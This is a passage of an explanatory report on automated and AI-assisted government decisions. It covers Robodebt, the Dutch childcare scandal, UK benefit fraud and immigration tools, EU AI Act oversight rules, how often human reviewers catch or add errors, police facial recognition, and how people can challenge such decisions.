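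Under the old procedure, an officer handled a mismatch before the agency raised a debt. The planned savings depended on removing the officer from most cases. From September 2016 the agency sent out 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The agency did not explain in the notices how it had calculated the debts.

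Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Tribunal members later set aside some debts because an average alone could not prove that a person owed money. The agency applied each ruling to the individual case but otherwise ignored it. It did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, as it settled a case in the Federal Court.

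The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a Royal Commission, estimated that the scheme had raised debts against about 433,000 people. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, put the eventual cost to taxpayers at about A$2 billion, more than the package was supposed to save.

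The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and it referred individuals for further investigation in a sealed chapter. It thought that the 20,000 files reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the overpaid money, so the earlier triage had worked reasonably well. Officials went wrong when they stopped checking and assumed that hundreds of thousands of lower-priority mismatches were also debts.

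### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, human review of flagged cases did not prevent harm to families. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The authority had trained the model on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model was separate from SyRI, the data-linking system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020.

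One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Officials needed to know whether an applicant lived in the country lawfully, and nationality was a poor substitute because foreign residents can also be entitled to the benefit.

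Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who reviewed applications flagged by the software were not told why the scores were high. They therefore had no particular fact to confirm or rule out.

The authority could stop a family's payments while it investigated. If it found a missing document or a small unpaid contribution to the childcare costs, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back, because it read the law as allowing either the full benefit or none. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that reading until October 2019. Parents faced bills of tens of thousands of euros. If officials accused them of intent or gross negligence, they could not get an ordinary payment plan.

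The model selected only some of these families. Investigators chose others by targeting entire childminding agencies and stopping benefits for the parents who used them. The harsh treatment that followed did more damage than the selection. If a fair check had followed every false flag, most families would have lost some time and perhaps been paid late.

A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020 in a report titled *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. The state offered each affected parent at least €30,000, cancelled many debts and promised more to those with larger losses. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many were still waiting for full compensation.

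### Britain's benefit fraud models

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the UK's algorithm register, describes a machine learning tool that assesses these requests for fraud risk before DWP pays them. Staff review the requests it flags. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the model profiled around a million people in one year.

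DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25 and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between zero and £60 million of this. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports a letter to MPs in which the department's top official said that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. At the 2024–25 average of about £570 per advance (£0.8 billion ÷ 1.4 million), 7,000 advances come to about £4 million. The reported saving is therefore close to the total value of the refused advances, so any refused by mistake would also count as savings.

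Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the model is three times better than manual sampling at finding high-risk claims. That is an improvement, but most of its flags could still be wrong. For example, if sampling found fraud in 2% of requests, the model would find it in 6% of the requests it flagged, and the other 94% would come from honest claimants waiting for money they needed quickly.

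DWP has released two bias tests of the model. Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the first under freedom of information rules. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that this test found statistically significant disparities linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality, though DWP had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

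The second test is DWP's own *UC Advances model fairness assessment*, published in July 2025. In it, DWP considers the statistics for each group alongside the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the delay to payments to decide whether the model is a reasonable and proportionate control. These factors are sensible, but DWP is judging its own tool, and a large disparity can still pass if DWP thinks the fraud is serious enough.

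The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, asked whether the model used nationality as a risk factor. After a site visit and access to classified information, the IMA (2026) said DWP had assured it that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor. This does not contradict the first test, because a model that ignores nationality can still flag foreigners more often if it uses facts that tend to go with being foreign, such as a short work history in the UK. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether that happened here.

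DWP is now extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. DWP has also piloted models for claims involving self-employment, savings, housing costs and undeclared partners, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Even claimants who pass a review have to find bank statements and other documents, and may fear losing their income in the meantime.

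### Sorting immigration cases

From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal campaign group Foxglove said that applicants from a secret list of countries automatically got red. Officials examined red applications more sceptically, took longer over them and refused more of them. The two groups argued that these refusals then helped to justify treating the same nationalities as risky. They asked for a judicial review. The Home Office did not accept their criticisms, and it dropped the tool in August 2020 before a court could rule on them.

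The Home Office has since used another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, to recommend which people immigration enforcement should deal with first and what action to take. Documents that Privacy International obtained under freedom of information law and published in 2024 show that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The Home Office describes the tool as a set of rules, not machine learning, and says an official reviews every recommendation.

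Canada's immigration department developed Chinook in 2018 to help officers process applications faster. It copies details from the main case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can view many applications on one screen without opening each file. It can also highlight keywords and supply standard wording for refusals. The department says that Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. Even so, it affects how closely officers read applications, because an officer who never leaves the spreadsheet can easily miss a letter explaining an unusual career change.

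The Federal Court considered Chinook in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), after an officer refused an Iranian businessman a work permit. The judge found that the officer, not the software, had made the decision, and said a court should ask whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not AI had contributed to it. Later rulings have mostly followed this approach and expected applicants to show how the tool made their own case unfair. An applicant can win if the reasons make no sense. But if the officer skimmed the file and used plausible standard wording, the reasons may look adequate and the applicant will struggle to prove otherwise.

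### Unequal chances without a biased tool

People don't want officials' attention in fraud triage, but they do want to be near the top of the list when a public body hands out something scarce, such as housing. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) show mathematically that ranking people for scarce help can produce large gaps between groups even if every ranking is correct and nobody discriminates within a category.

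One way to allocate limited help is strict ranking, where everyone in the top category gets help first, then everyone in the next, until the places run out. In the category where they run out, each person's chance is the number of places left divided by the number of people in that category. With 100 places, 80 people in the top category and 50 in the second, 20 places are left for the second category, so each person in it has a 40% chance. If ten more people join the top category, that chance falls to 20%, although nothing about the people in the second category has changed. In both cases, anyone in a third category gets nothing. Another rule, weighted allocation, reserves a fixed share of places for each category.

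The size of the gap between two groups depends heavily on how an official measures it. Suppose 40% of one group and 1% of another get help. The difference is 39 percentage points, and the first group is 40 times as likely to get help. If a slightly larger budget raises both rates by one point, the difference is still 39 points, but the first group is now only about 20 times as likely to get help. When help is very scarce, a small budget cut can therefore make one group's relative chances far worse while the percentage-point difference, the official's usual measure, barely changes.

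Moon and Guha apply this to shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024. They assume the city puts families ahead of single adults for permanent housing. Refugees in the shelters were more likely to be in families, so the rule favours them without mentioning refugees. If the city could house only 5% of people in the shelters, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get a home. The gap is about one person in a hundred, but it gives refugees a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults would cut that advantage to 13%.

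This is a simplified model of one round of allocation, not a study of a working tool, and Moon and Guha chose its weights arbitrarily. It also cannot settle whether the gap is unfair, since there are good reasons to house children first. It is useful in practice because it shows that better predictions will not remove a gap of this kind. Somebody has to choose between strict ranking and reserved shares, and that choice ought to be public.

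### The case for triage

An office that cannot deal with every case at once has to sort them, and the alternatives to software have their own faults. Taking cases in order of arrival is less neutral than it sounds, because people who find forms difficult join the queue late. It can also leave a person in danger waiting behind hundreds who are not. A lottery treats everyone alike, even when some needs are much more urgent than others.

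Backlogs do harm too. In June 2023, more than 175,000 people in the UK were waiting for a first decision on asylum, most of them without permission to work. If a tool can pick out straightforward claims for officials to grant quickly, those people can work and settle sooner, and staff have more time for difficult cases.

Sorting by hand is also prone to bias. Dutch investigators chose which childminding agencies to pursue without a model, and the weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study gave weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. A tool's biases are at least easier to measure than an official's, because an auditor can run thousands of files through the tool and compare the results.

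There are good reasons to use triage, but they support some uses more than others. The harm from a false positive depends largely on what happens to the person before anyone properly reviews their file. Since 2018 Canada has used machine learning, separately from Chinook, to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. The system can approve the eligibility part of simple applications but leaves refusals to officers. If it wrongly classes an application as complex, the applicant gets the ordinary check that everyone used to get. Under Robodebt, by contrast, a wrong flag became a debt unless the person could disprove it.

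### What Australia has changed since Robodebt

Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions in early December 2026. The Commission had recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites and algorithms open to independent experts. It also recommended considering a body that could audit automated decisions. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations it responded to, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

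Progress since then has been slow. The government consulted the public on a consistent framework from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework in July 2026. It also reports that only four of 23 agencies with power to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

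Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises its main duties. Agencies would have to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. They generally could not automate discretionary judgements. The bill has not passed, and a private member's bill has little chance without the government's support.

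Meanwhile, automation has spread. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, passed in August 2026. In July, iTnews reported that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Santow and Sacher objected that it had few safeguards for such a sensitive area. Some automated penalties for jobseekers were also due to resume in late October. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of a faulty IT system and failures to apply social security policy properly. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training.

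Parliament's most specific response has been to a sorting tool for aged care. Since November 2025, software has used information from human assessors to decide an older person's funding level, and the assessors could not override it. Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse were placed at a lower level of support. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill that would require the tool to support the assessors' professional judgement, not replace it, but the lower house had not passed the bill by July 2026.

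## What makes a check or an override effective?

A check is effective if it removes more mistakes than it adds. Reviewers can manage this if they have information that the AI output does not contain, time to use it and the power to disagree. The EU's AI Act will require some of these conditions, but not proof that the check works.

### What Article 14 will require

Article 14, which applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, is mainly a rule about design. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively while using them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

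An official may be able to disregard an AI system's output without being able to reverse its effect. For example, an official might reject a fraud flag, but the software keeps the claimant's payment frozen until someone in another department releases it.

Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to find out whether staff notice a fault in time to press it.

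A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the person operating the system.

However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot grant itself this exception, but a member state could exempt all its forces. The rule might then not apply in cases where a false match can lead to an arrest.

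### Twelve mistaken assumptions

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (TechDispatch, 2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, published it in September 2025. Two of the assumptions are about the technology. One is that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and the other is that it will hand unusual cases to a person. A benefits tool will not pass a claim with contradictory income records to a person unless someone has designed it to recognise the contradiction.

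Seven of these assumptions are about people and machines working together. Organisations assume that automation does not influence human judgement, that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, and that this human has real authority. They also assume that people and machines do better together, that the override controls work, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor tool. The other three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

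Even experienced reviewers can be misled by wrong suggestions. TechDispatch cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced group gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Reviewers who mean well can also be swayed by their employer's interests. In a study by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

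TechDispatch draws many of its examples from plane crashes, self-driving cars and failed medical software. These examples show how oversight can fail, but not how often. Staff at the Allegheny County child abuse hotline tended to resist wrong scores, which is evidence that some of these assumptions can hold in a well-run office.

### A review that adds mistakes

In an invented example, a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones but also overrides 3% of the correct ones.

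| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong outputs | 30 | 20 |
| 950 correct outputs | 921.5 | 28.5 |

The figures are averages, so two of them include half an output. The reviewer corrects 20 mistakes and makes 28.5 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to about 58. Her override rate is 4.85%. A manager who saw only that rate might think she was reviewing the outputs properly, because she disagrees with the tool about as often as it is wrong.

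To find out whether she helps, the office has to measure three things: the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of wrong outputs she overrides and the share of correct outputs she overrides. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

(share of wrong outputs overridden × number wrong) > (share of correct outputs overridden × number correct)

If she catches 40% of the mistakes, she corrects 20. If she also overrides more than about 2.1% of the correct outputs (20 ÷ 950), she adds more mistakes than she corrects.

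That limit tightens as the tool improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, she would correct 8 and could override no more than 0.8% of the correct ones (8 ÷ 980). If she still overrode 3% of them, she would add about 29 mistakes while correcting 8, raising the total from 20 to about 41. An office that buys a better tool should therefore test its reviewers again.

With only two possible answers, such as "flag" and "do not flag", a simpler test is whether more than half of the overrides are right. Here only 20 of 48.5 are, or 41%.

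The office should count each kind of mistake separately and decide how many of one it would accept to avoid one of the other, because some may do more harm. If the 20 corrections saved families from losing their income and the 28.5 new mistakes were small overpayments, the office might reasonably keep the review even though it increased the total number of mistakes.

The office can get these numbers by having someone re-examine all the overrides and a random sample of the accepted outputs without knowing what the tool or the reviewer concluded. About 3% of the accepted outputs in this example are wrong (30 ÷ 951.5), so a sample of 500 should contain about 16 mistakes.

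### What reviewers see, and when

A reviewer who records a view before seeing the output cannot simply copy it. TechDispatch suggests this for non-urgent tasks. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested similar arrangements in a 2021 experiment in which 199 people chose healthier meal ingredients with advice from a simulated AI. Participants who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who saw it immediately with an explanation. They also liked these arrangements less, so staff may look for ways around them.

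Reviewers who decide before seeing the tool's answer may stick to their first answer even when the tool is right. Participants in Grgić-Hlača's experiment on risk predictions rarely changed theirs. An office that has reviewers decide first should check how often their second answers are better than their first.

Reviewers also need enough time, and a manager can work out in advance whether they will have it. If a proper check takes six minutes, an official can do 70 in a seven-hour day. A tool that flags 700 cases a day would need ten officials. With three, each case would get less than two minutes. The office could then raise the tool's threshold so that it flags fewer cases, or take no action on a flagged case until somebody has checked it. TechDispatch cites research from aviation that time pressure can make automation bias worse, though there is less direct evidence from benefit offices.

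Extra time helps little if the official can only reread the output. Reviewers need access to the original records, as the hotline staff had. The software's own explanations are a weaker substitute. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also cited by TechDispatch, wrong treatment recommendations with easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate. But other studies have found that explanations reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. A benefit official is therefore better off with a link to the disputed payslip than with a note that "income history" raised the score.

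Asking reviewers for reasons can make them more careful, but not if they only have to give reasons when they disagree with the tool, as with the Home Office's tool for prioritising immigration cases. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or accuracy. That supports asking for reasons whether reviewers agree or disagree, although the experiment did not test people who had to write the same explanation 70 times a day. A short note of the fact that settled the case is harder to reuse than a paragraph of standard wording.

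### Test cases and second reviewers

People are worse at finding mistakes when mistakes are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched pictures of cluttered luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Airports test screeners by adding fictional weapons to real X-ray images at unpredictable moments and telling them immediately whether they spotted the weapon. A benefit office could do the same with invented claims that contain known mistakes, as long as it removed them before they affected payments or statistics. It should also plant correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

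If a reviewer catches 40 of 100 planted mistakes, their true catch rate is roughly 30% to 50%. The planted mistakes must also resemble real ones, because staff who notice a birth date in the year 2190 may still miss an outdated address.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose two people like the reviewer in the earlier example work independently. If either can override an output, they catch 64% of the 50 wrong ones and leave 18. They also override almost 6% of the correct ones, which adds about 56 mistakes and brings the total to 74. If both must agree to an override, they catch only 8 of the wrong outputs but override only about one correct one, so the total is about 43. Only the second arrangement results in fewer mistakes than the tool's original 50.

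The AI Act's two-person rule for face matches follows the first arrangement, since either person can reject the match. This means more missed suspects but fewer wrongful stops, which is sensible if stopping an innocent person is the worse mistake.

Two reviewers are not independent if the second can see the first one's answer, or if both are looking at the same poor photograph. TechDispatch recommends that both work in parallel, without knowing each other's decision, when the first judgement might influence the second. It cites a laboratory study by Jan Schikora on having two people take a decision, but that study found that pairs in a bribery game were more corrupt than individuals, so adding a second reviewer does not guarantee a better decision.

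Outside auditors can test all of this. TechDispatch recommends that they examine how much staff depend on the output, whether staff see it too early, whether the screen is usable and whether the organisation welcomes disagreement. It also recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. These audits take place after the decisions, so they may come too late for the claimants already affected, though they can protect later ones.

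### Who can switch the tool off?

Overriding one wrong output does not stop the tool from producing more. Somebody therefore needs the authority to suspend the tool, and reviewers need a way to reach that person. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

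Essex Police paused live facial recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force did so before the regulator audited it.

A suspension is easier to order if the authority has agreed on the conditions beforehand. For example, it could decide that three false alerts in a day will stop a deployment, or that a significant difference between ethnic groups will stop all use of the tool. Otherwise the person deciding has to weigh an uncertain harm against arrests that colleagues can already count.

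### A live face match, from camera to arrest

In an invented example, Amara walks past a police camera in London. The software compares her face with the watchlist and scores her similarity to a woman wanted for missing court at 0.66. The Met used a minimum threshold of 0.64 in its deployments in early January 2026, so officers receive an alert.

An operator compares the two pictures and can reject the match, perhaps because the ears are clearly different. If the operator thinks the match is plausible, an officer nearby may stop Amara and ask who she is. The officer can also look at her documents and check police records for a scar or a date of birth. If she is somebody else, the officer should let her go. If she is the wanted woman, the officer still has to confirm that the warrant is current before arresting her.

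The operator's check is weaker than the street officer's because the operator has only the pictures that the software has already compared. The officer has new information, but gets it by stopping someone who may have done nothing wrong. A good street check therefore limits the harm of a false match but does not prevent all of it.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed both checks during six of the Met's early trials, and published their results in 2019. The software produced 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 of them, and officers lost four people in the crowd. Officers checked the identity of the other 22 people, and 14 of them were false matches that the operators had accepted.

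Today's software is much more accurate. South East Londoner, a local news site, reports from the Met's deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is based on only eight alerts, seven of them false, but the improvement is too large to be explained by the small sample.

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met's cameras scanned more than three million faces and officers made 962 arrests. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people and that none of them was arrested. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. In those four cases, officers may have spotted the mistake or may not have reached the person. Mistaken stops can last longer,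 as in 2024, when officers held Shaun Thompson for about 30 minutes.

Ten false alerts in three million faces is about one in 300,000, which is the risk to a passer-by. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, about one in 180 on the 2025 figure. Neither rate measures how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. In a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, the Met's software recognised about 89% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 0.6. A higher threshold would normally miss more of them.

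### Correct alerts that lead nowhere

Even a correct match may not justify any action. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives the outcome of each deployment. These are the first four deployments of the year, each with a watchlist of more than 16,800 people.

| Place, January 2026 | Faces seen (estimate) | Alerts | Arrests | Other outcome | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
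| Ilford | 18,285 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Harrow | 15,810 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Harlesden | 5,940 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hammersmith | 20,955 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The Met classed none of the 33 alerts as false, although it had left one unconfirmed. Yet 14 led to no action. There can be good reasons for that, such as when officers check a man under court restrictions and find that he is obeying them. But a watchlist with outdated entries would also produce correct matches and pointless stops. The Met could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing why each of the 14 alerts led to no action.

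A facial recognition trial can also be accurate but achieve little. The Met's fixed cameras in Croydon scanned 470,000 faces, produced one false alert and led to 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The police for London's railways spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that it also produced one false match, but no arrests directly from the technology.

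### False matches by ethnic group

Eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were black. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, even with only ten cases. More than half of the Met's deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average black populations, including Thornton Heath, where 40% of residents are black, according to *Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, a London Assembly statement by a member who opposes the expansion. Even if 40% of everyone scanned had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance only about once in 80 times.

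That does not prove the software is worse at distinguishing black faces. False matches usually pair people of similar appearance, so a watchlist with a high proportion of black men will produce more false alerts for black men. In the 2023 tests, the NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above, but did find one at lower settings. The Met would need to publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and of the people its cameras scan to separate the two explanations.

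The evidence of bias is much stronger for searches after the event. In these, an investigator takes a picture from CCTV or a phone and compares it with stored photographs. In December 2025, the Home Office published NPL tests of the software that forces across the UK used to search the Police National Database. The NPL measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match. These were the rates at one of the lower threshold settings:

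| Person in the search picture | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The Home Office admitted that the facial recognition software was "more likely to incorrectly include some demographic groups in its search results" (Hall, *'Urgent clarity' sought over racial bias in UK police facial recognition technology*). It said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

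Human review does not remove this kind of gap unless reviewers are better at spotting false matches for the groups with more of them. In 10,000 such searches for each group, the software would return about 4 false matches for white people and 990 for black women. If investigators rejected 90% of the false matches in both groups, fewer than one white person and 99 black women would remain under suspicion, so the ratio between the groups would not change.

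A higher threshold reduces the gap before anyone reviews the results, but it also produces fewer leads. The Guardian reported that police leaders raised the threshold after learning of the problem, then reversed the decision when forces complained. The change had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. The published figures do not include how many of the lost matches were correct, so they are not enough to judge whether the forces' complaint was justified.

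The ICO learned of the bias only about a week before the results became public. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing because the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police. An outside check like this depends on the police passing on test results promptly.

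### Audits of police forces

In August 2026 the ICO published findings from its audits of five police forces' use of facial recognition. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO wanted clear senior oversight of staff who use the technology, checks on accuracy and steps to reduce bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live facial recognition than for searches after the event.

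That difference is a concern because live deployments already get most of the public attention. The public can't see a detective running a search at a desk, but they can see a camera van and a warning sign, and the Met publishes figures for each live deployment.

The ICO's audit of the Met followed in November 2026 and made 29 recommendations, compared with an average of about 21 in the five earlier audits. The higher count doesn't show that the Met performed worst, because recommendations vary in seriousness and those in the earlier audits covered good practice as well as legal compliance. It would be more useful to check whether the force makes the changes and whether its reviewers then catch more false matches.

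### Arrests after a search

The best-known wrongful arrests come from the United States, where police ran a facial recognition search after a crime and then treated the result as stronger evidence than it was. The Washington Post had counted at least eight such arrests by January 2025. It found that police could probably have ruled out most of these people with ordinary checks, such as confirming alibis or comparing tattoos.

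Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020, over the theft of watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a blurred security image had returned his old driving licence photograph. Police put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked him. She had not seen the theft, only the same security footage. Mr Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

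In February 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face search had produced her name, and the victim then picked an eight-year-old picture of her from a set of photographs. The victim had not described a pregnant woman. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

In each case, the witness's identification depended on the software's match, so the two were not independent evidence. If the software finds an innocent lookalike, a witness is likely to see the resemblance too, and the line-up then repeats the software's mistake instead of testing it.

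Trained staff can make the same mistake. David White and colleagues (2015) gave people a photograph and the eight most similar faces that passport software had found, and asked whether the person was among them. Passport officers who used such software at work did no better than students, and both groups made errors in about half of the adult cases. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The Metropolitan Police states that a human always reviews a match from its own after-the-event searches and decides whether it is correct. The protection this review gives depends on who the reviewer is and what other information they can see.

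### Detroit's rules and their effect

Mr Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a search followed directly by a photo line-up. They may hold the line-up only if independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime.

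Suppose a search for a burglar returns a man named Carl. Detectives cannot show Carl's photograph to the victim straight away. If they find that his phone was near the house that night, or that he sold the stolen laptop, they may have enough to proceed. If they find nothing, the search result remains only a lead. The rules would have stopped the line-up that led to Mr Williams's arrest, and the one that led to Ms Woodruff's if police had no other evidence against her. They are a better safeguard than asking a second officer to compare the same two faces, because the other evidence can contradict the match.

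The settlement also required training on the technology's limits, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit matters because a rule for future arrests does not help people police have already charged.

The rules have changed what Detroit officers may do but do not bind other forces. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case, after a face search and a photo identification by the victim. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone records placed him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charge. Detroit's rules would have required other evidence before the photo identification, and looking for that evidence might have turned up the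 phone records.

It is harder to show that the rules have reduced wrongful arrests in Detroit itself. Such arrests usually become known only if the person finds out about the search and sues or talks to a journalist. Three cases from the city became public between 2019 and 2023. At that rate, even if the rules had changed nothing, there would be about a one in four chance that no new case would become public between the settlement and December 2026. A better measure would be the number of searches in which detectives looked for independent evidence, found none and left the person alone.

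## How can a person challenge a decision that AI influenced?

People can challenge AI-influenced decisions as they would any other official decision, by asking the public body to reconsider, appealing to a tribunal or going to court. Someone who only wants a wrong decision corrected may never need to mention AI. But to show that the AI tool was at fault, a person has to learn that officials used it, find out what it did and usually prove that it affected the result.

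Very few people in the UK have successfully challenged a decision that AI influenced. *Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025) reports that no UK court has yet upheld a challenge to automation based on the data protection rights to information about automated decisions or not to be subject to them.

### Finding out that AI was used

The Bristol benefit claimant in the earlier example lost her payments because an official relied on a fraud score. The office did not have to tell her about the score, but she can make a subject access request for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. The score is personal data even though an official made the decision. The office normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. It can withhold data if disclosing it would prejudice the prevention of crime, and a fraud team may well argue that this applies to the score.

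Freedom of information requests can reveal how a tool works in general, but departments often refuse them for similar reasons. Sinclair describes the Public Law Project's attempt to learn how a Home Office tool selects couples to investigate for sham marriage. The Home Office released an equality assessment with large parts blacked out. When the charity asked for the tool's criteria, the Home Office refused, and two tribunals upheld the refusal.

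The charity also keeps its own register, which listed 55 government tools as of 2025, according to Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. Such information can go out of date quickly. The Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* describes how a change in internal procedure made hard-won information about manual review useless.

### What an explanation must contain

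In the leading European ruling on explanations of automated decisions, a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to an Austrian woman, known as CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it replied that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts. It also sent her a score indicating that she was very creditworthy, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

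An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had not explained itself properly, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce that decision, thought the company had done enough. CK sued again, and an expert advised the court that she needed the mathematical formula and her value for each factor. The expert said the company should also supply scores it had calculated by the same method over a year, so that she could check this information.

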